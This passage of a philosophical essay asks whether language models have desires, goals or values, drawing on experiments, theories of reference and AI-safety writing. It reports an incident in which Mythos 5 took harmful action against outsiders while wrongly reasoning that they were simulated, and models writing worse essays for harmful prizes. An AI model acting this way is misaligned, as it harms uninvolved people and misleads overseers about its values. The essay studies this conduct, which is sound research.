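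The harmful prizes were projects that the models' training had probably taught them to reject, such as weapons research. After the researchers excluded replies in which a model refused to write, the entries for these prizes won only 40.5% of contests against entries written with no prize.

Zhou and Ackerman treat this as a response to an external cue, and as a sign that the models had taken in what the prize was. But the outcome also affected how well the models worked. If a person wrote a poor essay because a good one would pay for weapons, we would say she wanted to stop the weapons. There is a hint of the same effect in the main experiment, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the widest gap between prizes. The post attributes this to models writing worse for policies they ranked low, rather than better for policies they ranked high.

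A trained habit could explain the poor writing equally well. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that its owner opens the door when it whines. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, a learned habit is more likely. Researchers could test the models similarly by telling them that the sponsor will fund the harmful project unless their essay wins. A model that wanted to stop the project would write better, but one only reacting to the mention of harm would still write worse.

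### What the models believed about the sponsor

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that the models could probably tell that the scenario was fake. This is a serious objection, because a prize gives an agent a reason to try harder only if the agent thinks that trying will help to bring it about. Let V be how much more a model values the high-ranked prize than the low-ranked one, b the probability it gives to the sponsor's being real, and p the amount by which extra effort would raise its chance of winning. Then the additional reason to make an effort for the better prize is

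b × p × V.

Suppose two models have the same p. One puts V at 100 but gives the sponsor only a 1% chance of being real, while the other puts V at 1 and is certain the sponsor is real. They have equally strong reasons to try harder, so we can't tell from their essays which cares more about pandas.

The post's author replied that harmful prizes did change the writing, even though they appeared in the same sort of prompt. The author also replied that when models reasoned before answering, their reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion, according to two other language models that assessed it. The first reply is weaker, because a model could have a habit of writing badly when harm comes up without believing in the sponsor. The written reasoning is better evidence, although a model may never question whether a scenario is real unless somebody asks.

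Smith and colleagues asked models whether they found scenarios from a benchmark meant to measure honesty convincing, and the larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing. Models still play along. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as an agent guarding secret documents after a possible breach, described its ramrod posture and assured the President that everything was secure. When the researchers told it that it could stop roleplaying, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself.

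They describe the general difficulty in terms of belief, desire and action. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. A zoologist can infer what an animal believes from what it does because she is fairly sure that it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs may change with the wording of the prompt, so a single action fits many combinations of belief and desire. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem about the man at the drinks machine is similar, but the unknowns in it are a want and a way of choosing.

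### No human comparison

Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competition. The post's author agreed that human data would be useful, but said it was beyond the project's scope and budget and that the main point stood without it. That is true if the main point is only that consistent choices don't guarantee an incentive. But Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that the preferences don't motivate models as equivalent ones might motivate living creatures, and they have no data on how living creatures perform in this competition. A professional translator may take the same care whichever charity receives the fee, even if they prefer one. If people also won only 51% of contests when writing for the prize they preferred, the test would fail to detect desires that people do have.

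The prompts may have made this more likely. They told the model to focus solely on its topic and not to mention the competition, so a model that followed them might have ignored the pandas. But the harmful prizes had an effect despite the same instruction, which suggests that the instruction didn't make the models ignore prizes altogether.

The same reader wondered whether the models behaved differently because they knew someone was studying them. In a reply on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the author doubted that these models were sophisticated enough for this to be a problem, but expected it to become one. Zhou and Ackerman had not tested the most advanced models, because of the cost.

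### How motivated are you?

One commenter thought earlier work had already found preferences that drive behaviour, and cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining computer code and low ones to tasks such as counting to a billion. When the researchers asked again, the new ratings correlated with the old at 0.88 on average.

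In separate sessions, the researchers showed the models two tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, its rating for the chosen task was on average 12 points above its rating for the other. But the researchers stopped each answer as soon as the model named its choice, and used other sessions to test how well models did the tasks. The model may have expected to do the work, but the researchers again recorded a statement of preference.

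Reported motivation also correlated with the quality of the work, at between 0.33 and 0.41 depending on when the model gave its rating. According to the post, this compares different tasks, whereas the competition held the task constant and varied only the prize. A model that reports little enthusiasm for a task may just be predicting that it will do it badly. The data give this some support, since the models' overall ratings correlated at 0.80 with a factor made up of mastery and lack of fear. But the ratings correlated at 0.90 with a factor made up of interest, challenge and value, so expected performance is unlikely to explain them fully.

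In an experiment closer to Zhou and Ackerman's, Nahum and colleagues kept the tasks the same and added a sentence to the prompt. Promising the model $1,000 raised its reported motivation, but promises and encouragement had mixed effects on its work. Telling it that the task was meaningless or hopeless lowered both its reported motivation and the quality of its work. In both studies, the researchers found it easier to make models do worse than to make them do better by offering something. To suggest hopelessness, however, Nahum and colleagues told the model there was no point in trying hard, which is nearly an instruction not to try. The plea for effort is nearly an instruction too. Both results fit Christiano's idea that a model's wants come from its prompt.

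Some of the ratings seem to copy human ones. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Survey participants expected a typical human to be keen on this, but not an AI. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, and make no claim about an internal state. This limited claim is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a model can prefer one task to another, in the sense of reliably choosing it, and still do no better work when the prize is one it prefers.

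Chatbots are hard to test partly because, for them, speaking and acting are nearly the same thing. Smith and colleagues observe that the best evidence that a person is being deceitful is an action that contradicts what they say. If a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. Mazeika and colleagues warn that GPT-4o, if asked directly, may deny that it values one country's people above another's, although its choices between paired options imply that it does. It isn't obvious that answering "A" to a paired choice reveals its values any better than the denial does. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that can, for example, write and run programs, because their actions can conflict with their words.

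### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on a very simple task. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid by moving one square at a time, and it could see the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and others full of walls. The researchers treated choosing moves on a shortest path as the sign that the model was pursuing the goal.

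The model made more mistakes on bigger grids and among more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers took away the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers guess that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

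Behaviour alone doesn't show why the model made a mistaken move. It might have been pursuing something other than the goal, or pursuing the goal with an inaccurate representation of the grid. To find out, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but on average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

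The researchers then worked out the best moves on this reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map, so many may have come from a false belief rather than a lack of interest in the goal. The figure ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes.

There are reasons for caution about these figures. With only four possible moves, and often two equally good ones, some mistakes will match an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better (86.9%) than the reconstructed one, so the map is at best a rough copy of what the model uses. Editing the model's internal activity in a single layer did not change its moves, which changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, at particular points in the text.

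Altering the grids showed that the key drew the model towards it, and the probe offered an explanation for mistakes that behaviour left ambiguous. The researchers needed the model's behaviour to interpret the probe's results, as Friedman and Duede would expect. But in Lewis's terms the map is more like a belief than a desire, since a model told to avoid the goal square would need the same map.

A second probe tested for plans, which are closer to goals. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time. Before the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves all correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is modest evidence that the model internally represented part of its route. The goal itself came from the prompt, and the experiment did not test whether the model would keep that goal in another situation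 or weigh it against anything else, as it would a value.

### Harm, when asked and when acting

In July 2026, during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, an AI model took harmful action against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes how the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, behaved in simulations of the incident. It often took the harmful action in circumstances where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

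Someone who had only asked the model questions might have said that it valued not harming people. Its behaviour makes this doubtful, but could be explained in more than one way. The model may care about outsiders but care more about finishing its task, although a value that regularly gives way to an ordinary assignment has very little weight. Or the model may not care about outsiders at all, since it could recognise harm without caring about it, as burglars can when they know that burglary harms people.

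The model may also have believed one thing when asked and another when acting. This is the problem of the sponsor again, and if the model did take the people to be simulated, its conduct is weaker evidence about its values. That excuse is less convincing because the model's grounds for it were invalid. People who want to carry on with something often find a poor reason to think that nobody will get hurt, though a model's poor reason could also be simply a mistake in reasoning.

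Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. This is sensible whichever explanation is right, because a model that too easily concludes that people aren't real may also behave badly towards real people.

Models did worse work for harmful prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, while Mythos 5 continued with something it would have called harmful. These were different models in very different situations, so the results don't contradict each other. But an aversion to harm that appears in an essay competition may be missing when an agent has a task to finish. To call the aversion a value with any confidence, a tester would have to find out what the model took to be real in each test, and see the aversion prevail in many situations where, unlike in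 a choice between "A" and "B", acting on it hinders the model's progress on its task.

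## Can examples name the subject and leave theory to explain it?

Suppose testers found that a model's aversion to harm prevailed in many situations where it slowed the model down. Some people would call the aversion a value, while others would say that a value also requires feeling or endorsement. Examples of behaviour don't settle this dispute, and philosophers judge theories partly by how well they fit examples. It may be better to use examples to show what people are talking about, as a jar of water shows a chemist what to analyse, and leave a theory to explain it later. This would offer a way out of the paradigm-case dilemma, whose fourth premise is that whether "goal" applies to an AI isn't settled until somebody has a theory.

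### Naming water before chemistry

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many words for substances and species work like this. On their view, speakers use samples to fix what "water" refers to, and the word then applies to anything with the same underlying nature as the samples, even if nobody knows what that nature is. They were opposing the view that "water" means whatever fits a description in speakers' minds, such as "the clear liquid in rivers". In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He held that this liquid isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart.

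Speakers can be badly wrong about the samples and still name something. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes Kripke's remark that if cats turned out to be demons, we should conclude that cats are not animals, not that there are no cats. Reinikainen also cites Richard Miller's historical example of medieval scholars, who were very mistaken about the nature of magnets but could hardly have been so unless they were referring to magnets.

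If "goal" works like "water", people fixed its reference long ago with samples such as hungry dogs and determined neighbours. An AI system then has goals if it shares the relevant inner nature, whether or not anyone has discovered what that is. On this view, premise 4 of the dilemma rests on a confusion between what is settled and what people know. Those who think a goal is only a pattern of behaviour can't use this reply, because it implies that a system could behave exactly like the samples and have no goals, just as Putnam's liquid looks like water but is a different substance.

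### The echidna problem

Any sample belongs to many kinds. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's example is an echidna, which is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. If someone points at it and names "that kind of thing", something has to determine which kind the name refers to. Similarly, a dog scratching at a door is an example of a system that reaches an outcome despite obstacles, an animal that represents the outcome, and an animal that feels frustrated. An AI might reach outcomes despite obstacles without feeling frustrated.

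Reinikainen raises two objections to the obvious solution, which is to add a description such as "that animal species". First, if cats turned out to be demons, nothing would fit the description, so there would be no cats. Second, the person doing the naming would already need a word for animal species, which raises the same problem again. Children also learn "dog" before "animal".

Stanford and Kitcher (2000), in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*, add contrast cases, which they call foils. Schloeder (2025), in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes their definition, on which a natural kind term comes with

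- a range of samples,
- a range of foils, and
- a list of properties such that every sample has all of them and every foil lacks at least one.

The term refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause each of these properties in each of the samples and that none of the foils has. For gold, the properties include being easy to hammer into shape and to draw into wire, and the constitution is having atomic number 79. If no constitution meets the condition, the term refers to nothing, although people may use it for years before they find this out.

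Reinikainen thinks some names need no description. In his view, such a name attaches to the property that explains most of a thing's other properties. A cat's genes and ancestry, for example, explain why it has whiskers and hunts, whereas being a mammal doesn't explain all of this. He claims this only for familiar things that people can observe, such as water and elephants, and not for theoretical terms such as "electron". "Goal" seems to fall between the two, since people can see a dog scratching at a door but can't see its goal.

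### Do the samples of goals share an inner nature?

We can try Stanford and Kitcher's recipe on "goal". The samples might be a homing torpedo, a rat in a maze, a commuter who finds a way round a closed road and a chess engine, and the foils a clock, a gun and the marble in the bowl. The list of properties might include reaching the same outcome from different starting points and recovering from disturbances. But the marble has both, and a foil must lack at least one property on the list, so the list needs another. We could add that the system stops pursuing an outcome once the outcome has lost its worth. Some rats meet this condition, because they stop pressing a lever that delivers a food after an experimenter has put them off that food. The marble fails it, but so does the torpedo, which is one of the samples.

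The samples may simply be of different kinds. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds that biologists attribute goals in three ways:

- They attribute a goal to a process that reliably reaches an endpoint, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched or a tadpole becomes a frog.
- They attribute a goal to an animal whose behaviour comes from a mental representation of the outcome.
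- They speak as if evolution had given an organism reasons, as when they say that a female rat kills malformed pups because she knows they won't survive.

An insect that flies towards a light has a goal in the first way but not the second. A honeybee that eats other workers' eggs "wants" the queen's offspring to be reared, but only in the third way.

The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel disagreed about how to analyse the first kind of goal, but according to Okasha both assumed that they knew which processes were goal-directed and that these formed a natural kind. Okasha doubts this. "Goal-directed" is not a widely used term in general biology, and we can't learn how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a tadpole develops. People also tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so the supposed samples may have nothing in common except that they seem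 purposeful to us.

He thinks they might still share an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. This state need not be conscious. But to include the tadpole, we would have to say that its genes represent the adult frog, which is controversial. We could drop the tadpole, since Kripke allowed that the samples used to name gold might have included a little fool's gold, but we couldn't drop every awkward case this way. Kripke thought that if the samples turned out to be a real mixture, people might say there were two kinds of gold, or stop using the word. Here it seems better to say there are two kinds of goal, because both would still help us predict what things do.

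Tugby still looks for a single property of goal-directedness, and draws on the philosophical debate about dispositions. The comparison is promising because a wine glass and a dead leaf are both fragile despite their very different inner structures. If "goal" is more like "fragile" than like "water", then a torpedo and a dog can both have goals without sharing an inner nature. But then the word implies only a pattern of behaviour, which, by the dilemma's second premise, is too little to answer the further questions.

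The idea of a shared inner nature is most useful for a case like the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. It may represent the end of the level as a place to reach, or it may only react to whatever is in front of it. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan detours to their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. If a goal requires a representation of the endpoint, there is already a fact about whether the CoinRun agent meets that requirement. The chess engine meets it, because its code specifies what counts as a win. The assistant told to win at chess very probably represents winning too, but perhaps only as something the user wants.

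### Radium G

Even when samples share a nature, they may not settle every new case. Schloeder's example is lead. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy and his colleagues were studying a product of the radioactive decay of radium, then called Radium G. No chemical method could separate it from lead, but its atomic weight was about 206, while the published figure for lead was 207.1. They could have called it lead, or a different element with the same chemistry. Soddy described it both ways, and Schloeder finds no sign of a debate about which was correct. About ten years later, scientists usually spoke of isotopes of one element.

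Schloeder concludes that the existing meaning of "lead" left the question open. He argues that if Radium G had been lead all along, scientists should have tried to discover this, but they behaved as though they were free to choose. This doesn't quite follow, because their only doubt might have been about a word, which would have given them little reason to care which answer was correct. But it is hard to say what they could have looked for in the old samples to find the answer, since nobody had needed to distinguish chemical behaviour from weight before.

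Language models raise the same difficulty for "want". People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models that had consistently preferred one prize to another wrote no better when the preferred prize was on offer. English speakers had rarely met anything that had preferences but didn't work harder for what it preferred, so they had no reason to decide whether such a preference counts as wanting. Schloeder also cites the word "mother", which became unclear once one woman could provide the egg and another carry the child.

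"Goal" may not work like "water", even though both are common nouns. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) tested how people use one biological term and found that descriptions and causal links to samples both help to determine what it refers to. It argues that no one theory of reference is likely to fit all natural kind terms. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, agree that samples can't single out one kind, and propose that relevant future theorists help to settle what a term refers to. If they are right, the question of whether a chatbot has goals could already have an answer, but that answer would depend partly on a theory nobody has produced yet.

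Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim about words, since people could truly say that a puddle was water before they had any theory of water. But the water example refutes the premise for "goal" only if the samples share one inner nature, and Okasha's doubts make that unlikely for a list that includes torpedoes and tadpoles. A shared nature is more likely for people, dogs and rats, whose brains have a common ancestry. Someone who used only those samples could say that an AI either has the same kind of inner state or doesn't, but an operator who wanted to know whether the AI would resist shutdown would still have to find out whether it has that state.

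The samples for "value" are too similar. Nearly all the clear cases are human, such as a judge's fairness or a friend's loyalty, and so are the best contrast cases, such as a smoker's craving. Comparing the judge with the smoker may suggest that a value requires endorsement. But everyone in these samples who endorses anything also has feelings, so the comparison can't show whether endorsement without feeling would be enough. To find out, we would need a clear case of something that endorses its priorities and feels nothing. An AI might fit that description, but it isn't a clear case, because people disagree about whether it would have values.

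### Furniture, snails and consciousness

The philosopher Keith Frankish presents believers in phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, with a choice much like the paradigm-case dilemma. If they define it as something extraordinary, such as a non-physical property that people know infallibly, it probably doesn't exist. If they define it as something modest, such as a disposition to judge that one is having wonderful experiences, it is no longer what they meant. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, tries to avoid both outcomes by defining it through examples. His positive examples include seeing a page, picturing the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear after nearly having a road accident, and dreams. His negative examples include fingernail growth, the release of growth hormone, and a person's knowledge that six times four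 is twenty-four while she isn't thinking about it. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

He compares this to explaining "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps, and then saying that doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners don't count. Most people can go on to classify a dresser, though few could say what furniture is. He states or relies on several conditions:

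- The positive and negative examples must be varied.
- Only one obvious category must fit them. He could draw rectangles for his eight-year-old daughter on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, because he knew she wouldn't take "rectangle" to mean a shape on the left.
- The category must be real. The definition fails if the positive examples are a hodgepodge with nothing important in common.
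- The definition must leave people free to wonder about unclear cases. It should not decide in advance whether a snail is conscious.

"Goal" easily meets the first condition but has trouble with the second. Someone given the torpedo and the commuter as examples will probably think of reaching an outcome despite obstacles. Someone given the commuter and a hungry dog may think of wanting something. Both ideas are obvious, so the choice of examples largely determines the sense of the word. Schwitzgebel would advise leaving disputed cases such as the chess engine off the list and, if two concepts still fit, choosing the one that decides less in advance. This is sensible, and it gives researchers a subject to investigate without first deciding whether goals require feeling.

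Schwitzgebel's definition by example also casts doubt on part of the dilemma's third premise, that examples drawn from people and animals don't establish which differences matter. His reader doesn't need to be told which features of a dream to ignore. But this works for dreams and tables because readers share a habit of classifying them. They have no settled habit of classifying a system that plans a week's work and may forget it afterwards. The definition leaves that system undecided, as it does the snail. This is fine at the start of an inquiry but doesn't help someone who has to decide what to do with the system. The third premise therefore still stands for the cases in dispute.

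Frankish replied that Schwitzgebel's definition was so innocent that he could accept it. He agreed that people have the mental states on the list and that these may share some feature, but denied that this feature was the special felt quality that others believe in. A sceptic about AI could likewise agree that the commuter, the rat and the assistant have something in common, but deny that it is what people mean by wanting in the rich sense.

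"Value", used descriptively, meets the second condition rather better. If someone lists a judge's fairness and a friend's loyalty as examples, and contrasts them with a craving and a plan to catch the 8.15, most people will think of priorities that a person stands by. They would be unlikely to add the chess engine's aim of winning or the CoinRun agent's habit of running right to the list. Whether the assistant has values would remain open. Examples can therefore rule out values in some systems without showing that any AI system has them.

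### Intuitions as data

Perhaps it is enough for examples to help people choose between theories, even if they don't single out one meaning. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has compared intuitions in philosophy to experimental data in science. A definition of goal-directedness should mostly agree with our intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and anyone who rejects an intuition should have a good reason. Philosophers worked this way when they used the marble in the bowl to reject one definition after another.

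In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman went through earlier writing on goals, much of it about AI safety, and drew five tests for a definition from the intuitions they found there:

1. It should not let every possible utility function count as a goal.
2. It should make goals useful for explaining and predicting a system, and more useful the more goal-directed the system is.
3. More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their circumstances change.
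4. More goal-directed systems should have goals that reach further into the future.
5. A system should need only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but more goal-directed systems should pursue their goals more efficiently.

The first test deals with Shah's proof that every policy maximises something. The last relies on examples like one in *Focus*, a 2020 post by Shimi. A system can have a goal without being likely to achieve it. AlphaGo usually wins at Go, but it will consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, even though it is still trying to win.

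The three AI systems do well on different tests:

| Test | Chess engine | CoinRun agent | Assistant told to win at chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable goal | Winning | Reaching the right-hand end | Winning, or doing what the user asks |
| Useful for prediction | Very | Little more than "it runs right and jumps" | Often, but small changes in wording matter |
| Adapts to change | To any legal reply | To new obstacles, but not to a moved coin | To many kinds of setback |
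| Looks ahead | Within a game | Within a level at most | Across several games, if it keeps notes |
| Efficient | Extremely | Fairly | Varies between models |

The engine is the most efficient and the assistant is the most adaptable, but the tests include no rule for weighing efficiency against adaptability. Shimi and his co-authors didn't assume that every pair of systems could be ranked. They also made clear that they were collecting intuitions and did not accept all of them.

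They then applied the tests to existing proposals. Dennett's intentional stance did well on most of them, but it doesn't say what a goal is or what makes one explanation better than another. Kosoy's own definition is much more exact. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Kosoy measures complexity by the length of the shortest program, written K. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of starting assumptions about the world such that, for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by that standard,

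K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g.

D measures how far the starting assumptions depart from a standard set that covers every computable possibility, and is never negative. The formula requires that nobody can match the policy's success with a program only slightly longer than a description of what it is trying to achieve. Since π does as well as itself, we can put π in place of π′ and rearrange:

g ≤ K(π) − K(U) − D.

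Shah's recipe gives the creature that only twitches a utility function that spells out its whole policy, so K(U) is about as large as K(π), and g can't be much more than zero. Under the formula, the creature therefore barely counts as pursuing the goal of twitching exactly as it does, which agrees with nearly everybody's intuition. The results on the other tests were mixed. The definition links goal-directedness closely to efficiency, but it leaves out looking ahead and doesn't guarantee that a highly goal-directed system is easier to explain.

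However, intuitions are less independent than measurements. The test about looking ahead came almost entirely from people who worry about AI, because they worry about long-term plans. Psychologists, by contrast, will say that a rat has a goal even when the food is only a few steps away. And if Okasha is right that people tend to see purposes everywhere, their agreement about a case may mostly reflect that tendency.

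Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, objected to using what people say in the literature as a test. He would rather look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and if there isn't one, conclude that the arguments are wrong. As a simple definition to start from, he offered a paradigm case of a goal-directed system, which represents a way the world could be, compares plans for bringing it about, and acts on the best one. Other systems are goal-directed if they are relevantly similar to it. He liked this definition because it makes people ask what the similarity has to be relevant to. Shimi replied that it would be very hard to prove that no suitable definition existed, but he agreed that intuitions should guide the search and that a definition could violate some of them.

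Schwitzgebel and others who treat clear cases as data reject premise 3's claim that the cases don't show which differences matter. They are partly right, since cases can rule out some theories. The marble counts against the claim that returning to the same place is enough for having a goal, and AlphaGo's defeats count against the claim that success is necessary. But several theories remain, and they imply different answers about the assistant. Choosing between them requires a reason beyond the cases, so premise 3 is weaker than it looked but still strong enough for the dilemma.

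The method is less advanced for values. None of the five tests measures whether a priority has weight against others or whether the system endorses it. Researchers could design tests that do, but they would disagree about some of the data, such as whether a miser who despises his own stinginess values money.

### A cluster of traits

Richard Ngo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that people should expect a formal definition at all. He points out that nobody has one for tables or democracy. He would treat agency, which he uses as another word for goal-directedness, as a loose cluster of traits, and ask which traits are useful to include and how they affect one another. Philosophers call this sort of work conceptual engineering, meaning that they assess and improve concepts instead of just analysing the ones they have. Ngo's list has six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

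- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of actions
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or a long time ahead
- coherence, or being unified behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility, or changing its plans when circumstances change

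He wants to prevent harm. He would start with the kinds of AI that would be dangerous in a way that seems to involve agency, and work out what sort of thinking they have in common. He would then look for traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the AI's usefulness, and try to design training that stops those traits from developing.

This approach denies premise 4 in a different way from Kripke and Putnam. Kripke and Putnam say that there may already be a fact about whether an AI has goals. Ngo can say that whether there is such a fact matters little, because people can decide which differences matter once they know what they want to use the word for. An operator who wants to know about shutdown would learn more from a description of each system than from being told that all three have goals. The chess engine plans and chooses by outcomes, but it lacks self-awareness and scale. The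 CoinRun agent copes with unfamiliar obstacles, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it plans. The assistant can plan, change its plans and describe itself as an AI, but its coherence is doubtful because a new prompt can give it a different aim.

Shimi thought that goal-directedness probably had a core concept, close to the human kind, and that finding it first and then adapting it to AI safety was more efficient. He admired the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, known for his books on knowledge and causation. Halpern takes a core idea from philosophers' puzzle cases and alters it to suit a particular problem, even if the result looks odd beside ordinary language. Shimi also observed that the usual arguments about AI risk already rely on the intuitive concept. For example, the argument that an AI would try to improve itself depends on the assumption that a system with a goal tries to get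 better at achieving it.

This reply has some merit. One commenter on Shimi's work noted that an AI could be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making large changes too quickly for anyone to stop them, without having a goal. So somebody who collected every trait that makes AI dangerous would end up with a concept of danger, not of agency. Ngo avoids this by starting only with dangers that intuitively involve agency, but he therefore relies on a rough idea of agency from the start, which he presumably got from clear cases. Shimi came to think that his own distinction between starting from the concept and starting from the arguments was shaky. They seem to disagree mainly about how much work to put into the rough idea before shaping it.

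Ngo's denial of premise 4 succeeds for someone with a definite purpose, such as predicting resistance to shutdown. That person doesn't need a general account of goals, but does need a theory of which traits lead AI systems to resist, and that theory could be false. For instance, a system might have all six traits to a high degree and still accept correction because its plans include doing so.

The difficulty with values is that people use the concept for several purposes. Someone who wants to predict how an AI will behave in many settings may care only whether its priorities last and hold up under pressure. The commenter who mentioned nuclear weapons thought that goals mattered chiefly because humans have them, since nobody can ask whether an AI does what people want without some idea of what wanting is for people. That purpose requires a concept that fits people, including their mistakes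 and regrets. Those who worry about wronging an AI may need a different concept. Using a different word for each purpose would prevent some confusion. But while engineers can choose whichever concept predicts best, a company can't settle whether retraining a model wrongs it just by adopting a definition of "value" that requires feelings.
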